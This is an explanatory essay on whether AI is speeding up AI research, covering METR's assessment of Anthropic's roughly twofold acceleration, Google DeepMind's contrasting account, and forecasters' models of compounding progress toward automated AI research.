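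Cameras also miss much of what a skilled worker notices. A video might show a nurse going back to check on a patient without showing what made her worry. She could explain some of her reasons, but not what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which people reveal only through practice. Wyclif's Dust, a newsletter, uses his idea to argue that learning to be a plumber differs greatly from learning to be an actuary, even though people can write about both. A head camera also can't record how hard a plumber turns a wrench, though better sensors could help. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a glove called Tactus that researchers at Meta designed to record touch and hand position.

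Some of the most valuable skills are specific to one position, such as knowing how a particular factory's machines behave in damp weather. Davidson accepts that AI would have to learn these more slowly, by shadowing the person who does the job. Reed doubts that even very thorough recording would work quickly. He imagines every employee of TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, wearing a camera, narrating the work and answering the AI's questions. He suspects that it would take months to gather enough data to start training, that the first attempt would fail, and that developers would need more time to learn how to use the data. Transformer also reports that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current training methods.

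### Whether firms would share their data

Davidson is less sure that companies would agree to the recording. A firm's private data may be its main advantage over competitors. If it gives that data to an AI developer, every competitor might soon be able to buy the same skill. AI companies currently attract business customers by promising never to train on the customers' data.

He offers two reasons why firms might change their minds. An AI developer could make so much money from using the data across the whole economy that it could pay the firm more than the firm ever expected to earn. Or the firm could keep its advantage by having the developer train a model that only the firm can use. Some companies are already building businesses around private data. Clark describes Noeri, a start-up with $110 million in funding that wants to create many specialised models, each using a different organisation's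 data. But separate models would learn more slowly than one trained on everyone's data, and employees might refuse to help train their replacements.

A generous price might not be enough either. In an example from Forethought, three companies supply bread, butter and cheese to the sandwich industry, and each makes $1 a year. If the companies that sell their data share the remaining profit equally, the results are:

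| Companies that sell | Total profit | Profit per seller | Profit per company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 | – | $1 |
| Two | $5 | $0.50 | $4 |
| All three | $9 | $3 | – |

All three companies would gain from selling together, but each would do even better by refusing while the other two sold. If two companies expect the third to refuse, they won't sell either. Davidson isn't sure how realistic this is, and he expects competition to break such deadlocks, because a firm that refuses to use AI will lose business to one that uses it.

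Which of these happens depends on whether the firms compete with each other or need each other. Two accounting firms do the same work, so one that shares its data and cuts its prices puts pressure on the other. A bread supplier can't replace a cheese supplier, and a supplier with no close competitor can refuse to share its data for a long time. Reed thinks owners of such data have far more power than they realise. An AI company could try to collect the data itself by building factories and paying workers to wear sensors, but that would be slow and expensive. AI might therefore learn accounting within months and still lack the data to run an advanced chip plant, which would delay any takeoff that depended on making more chips.

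## How much AI has sped up AI research so far

Leading labs already use AI for much of their research, so outsiders can begin to measure whether AI makes the labs' models improve faster. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a gradable result.

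### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic also supplied measurements from pre-training and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model, according to METR's list, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

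The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At its old pace, Anthropic would have needed nearly two years to make the last year's progress.

The result relies partly on models that the public has never used. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR dated these models by the day most Anthropic employees could start using them. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Claude Mythos, with progress otherwise at its old rate. Evidence from the newer internal models makes a lasting change in the rate more likely.

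The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to assume how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of them fit the data about equally well. METR said that a true figure near 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it, and its team was not unanimous about the conclusion.

When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4 times. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Anthropic also had a fairly slow period before late 2025, which makes the later rise look steeper.

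METR based its conclusion on more than the index, but readers can't check most of the other evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR warned that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not settle the question.

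The public evidence alone supports some acceleration at Anthropic but doesn't establish a doubling. To accept a doubling, readers have to trust METR, which took no payment for the work apart from free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff disagreed about AI's share, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

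METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the pace of progress to double. Anthropic's training runs may well have kept getting larger, but steady growth in compute would produce roughly steady progress. METR had Anthropic's data on the compute used in each part of training, so it could check whether that growth had sped up.

That still leaves experiment compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to buy more chips for testing their ideas. He illustrates this with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt:

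software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experiment compute^0.45

If both inputs grew by the same factor, labour would account for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share falls below half.

Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for predicting a software intelligence explosion, provided that Anthropic did increase its experiment compute in step with labour, because a lab with a fixed stock of chips couldn't get the other 45% of the gain. One could still argue that AI deserves credit for that 45%, since the extra chips would have been less useful without it. Tadepalli infers the increase in compute from what Anthropic had reason to do, and the company's compute data could show whether it happened.

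New training methods can also speed up progress, even if AI does none of the research. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability and attributed it to reasoning models. OpenAI introduced the first reasoning model in 2024, during METR's comparison period, so the arrival of these models alone can't explain a later doubling. Further growth in reinforcement learning (RL) might explain part of it, which would point to better training data in the form of more RL environments.

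### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

The difference between 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out its two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research.
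2. The cause is plausibly the automation of research by AI, and not faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said AI had sped up research significantly, but less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below 2, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97.

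METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's previous risk report in May for overlooking the chance that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

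Anthropic wrote in a securities filing in early November that it might be about to meet the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The policy counts an expected doubling as much as an observed one, so the announcement is weak evidence that progress had already doubled.

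### Code written and research led

Anthropic publishes some much larger numbers about its use of AI. Citing another of its securities filings, Infobae reported in October 2026 that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. METR estimated the models' progress over roughly the same period at a factor of 2.

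Several things explain the gap. When code becomes easier to write, people ask for code they would not have bothered to write before, such as extra tests and single-use tools. Researchers also do much besides programming. If programming took half of a researcher's time, a tool that made it instant would only double their output. Experiments still have to wait for chips after their code is ready, and most ideas fail however quickly someone programs them.

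AI-written code helps with research. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. This advantage comes from being able to run many copies of an AI cheaply. It lets researchers test more ideas, but it isn't evidence that AI is better than they are at choosing which ideas to test.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This measure is closer to research itself than a count of code is. It is also better evidence of judgement, because leading a piece of work presumably requires Claude to decide what to do next as well as carry out instructions.

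But Anthropic based the 26% figure on ratings by its own models, and Epoch AI has found that models overrate their own work. The figure also doesn't show whether that 26% included the most important decisions. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although staff described "signs of life". Mowshowitz quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd that extends Anthropic's figures to near-full automation by the end of 2027. The projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over to AI than the first 26% was.

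Surveys of staff give large figures too. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it reported that technical staff felt about 4 times as productive as they would without AI. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt wanted to know exactly what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent on their answers. In October, staff answering informal polls with emoji put the gain from the best internal model at about 12 times. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. In May, it had found that an earlier Anthropic survey showed little about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

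A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a model-training script. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour results, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

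The comparison was with an older AI model, not with people working alone. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before the Mythos announcement, estimated that AI made research engineering about 1.6 times as fast at OpenAI and Anthropic. Multiplying the two speed-ups gives a rough total of about 2.9 times, far below the 12 times in the polls. The polls probably overstate the gain, although the 2.9 estimate could be too low, because Anthropic's internal models may be stronger than Fable 5 and a fixed task doesn't let people switch to work where AI helps most.

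### Google DeepMind's different account

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

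A month later, in an interview reported by The News International, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. This seems to differ from the earlier statement. Something may have changed in the meantime, but the two statements are also compatible. As ideas get harder to find, a lab needs more research labour just to keep up its old pace. AI could supply much of that labour, and so account for a large share of the gains, without making progress faster than before.

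It is harder to tell whether Google DeepMind and Anthropic really differ, because their automation figures measure different things. Google DeepMind counted code changes that needed any human steering or contribution, while Anthropic counted research work that Claude led under supervision. If a person reviewed and corrected a project that Claude led, the resulting code changes would fall into Google DeepMind's 88%. The capability indexes also differ, and METR's analysis shows that the choice of method can move one lab's result from 1.1 to 2.9. At 1.1, Anthropic's progress would look almost as steady as Google DeepMind's.

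The figure of 1.4 for all developers suggests that some of the difference is real, because we would expect a combined figure below Anthropic's if other labs had accelerated less. To find out how much of the difference is real, an outside team would have to apply one method to both labs, including their unreleased models. Until then, METR's assessment is stronger evidence about Anthropic than Google DeepMind's description of itself is about Google DeepMind, but we can't generalize it to the whole industry.

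### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. She argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two.

The first separates software from training compute. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their growth rates add. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. If training compute still contributes one, software has to contribute three to double the total from two to four, so software progress must be three times as fast. If software used to contribute two units out of three, software progress would have to be 2.5 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

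The second step separates labour from experiment compute. Cotra assumes that they matter about equally and that each can partly replace the other:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If only labour changes, it has to grow by the square of the gain in software progress, so a gain of 2 to 3 times takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The third step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing faster than before to sustain the new rate of progress. Cotra estimates that after several months of this, the gain in labour is perhaps 10-fold, which she notes is close to the 12-fold figure from the staff polls.

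Cotra compares the effect to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for each day outside, so in her account the advantage comes mainly from speed. This differs from giving each researcher the help of nine more, because large teams waste effort. She doubts that Anthropic could have sped up its research this much however many people it hired.

Each step depends on an uncertain input. If we start from 1.4, the acceleration across all developers, the first two steps require only 2.6 to 3.2 times as much labour. That is close to the 2.9 times suggested by METR's pilot and the earlier estimate. If Tadepalli is right that experiment compute also grew faster, the required gain in labour falls further.

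However, labour would have to grow by much more if it can't easily replace experiments. With an elasticity of substitution of 2/3, tripling software progress takes about 42 times as much labour. Anthropic estimated in April that it would need a gain of roughly 40 times to double overall progress. Cotra's formula puts no limit on what more labour can add, whereas an elasticity of 2/3 caps the gain at fourfold. Under that cap, a lab that has already tripled its software progress could raise it by only another third without more chips.

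### Whether the acceleration compounds

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She starts from the pace of late 2026, when AI had not yet automated all of a researcher's job, so her forecast covers a longer stretch than one that starts from full automation.

An invented example shows how much depends on compounding. Call the progress that Anthropic used to make in 12 months one step. At twice the old pace, the first step takes 6 months. The later ones depend on how much each step raises the pace:

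| Step | Months if the pace stays at 2× | Months if each step adds 20% to the pace | Months if each step doubles the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2nd | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3rd | 6 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 4th | 6 | 3.5 | 0.75 |
| Total for four | 24 | 18.6 | 11.3 |

In the last column, all the remaining steps together would take about three more weeks, and progress would become infinite after exactly a year. If it took two steps to double the pace instead of one, this would happen after two years. METR's main result can't be used to distinguish these cases, because it compares the average rate before October 2025 with the average rate after it. To see compounding, researchers would need to know whether the pace was still rising during the past year, and by how much.

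The last column also ignores the time needed to train each new model. Ord shows that this training time would prevent infinite growth and could slow the later steps a great deal. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. That counts against an early slowdown, but Anthropic redacted the details of the bottlenecks METR considered.

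Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, draws a more cautious conclusion than Cotra by dividing the loop into three links: more capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. He thinks the evidence for the first link is much stronger than before, because a moderate rise in capability brought a large increase in labour.

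Davidson has changed his mind less about scarce compute, which he still thinks could hold back progress later. In his view, the doubling rules out the strongest claims about a compute limit, since more labour has already sped up progress without hitting one. This is evidence against a ceiling of about twofold on research output, but a fourfold ceiling is still possible. If Anthropic also increased its experiment compute, as Tadepalli suggests, the doubling is weaker evidence against a limit than Davidson thinks.

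The third link looks somewhat stronger to him, because part of the recent gain came from progress getting easier, for example through reinforcement learning. Anyone who doubts that AI labour caused the acceleration should attribute more of it to progress getting easier. But that explanation favours an explosion only if labs can keep finding training methods that work as well as reinforcement learning has.

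Davidson therefore separates two forecasts. He now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an explosion after that. The gains so far come from AI taking over more of the work that people used to do. Once AI does all of that work, further acceleration will depend on making the AI researchers more efficient or better at research.

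Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's figures that AI makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast, which puts it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This is roughly an AI good enough that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the best human team without AI. Kokotajlo, whose forecast had been the earliest in the group, previously gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

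These forecasts start from METR's doubling, with 80% of it attributed to AI. If AI has contributed less than half of the acceleration, or if the true acceleration is closer to 1.4x than 2x, full automation could still arrive soon, but the past year would be much weaker evidence that it will.
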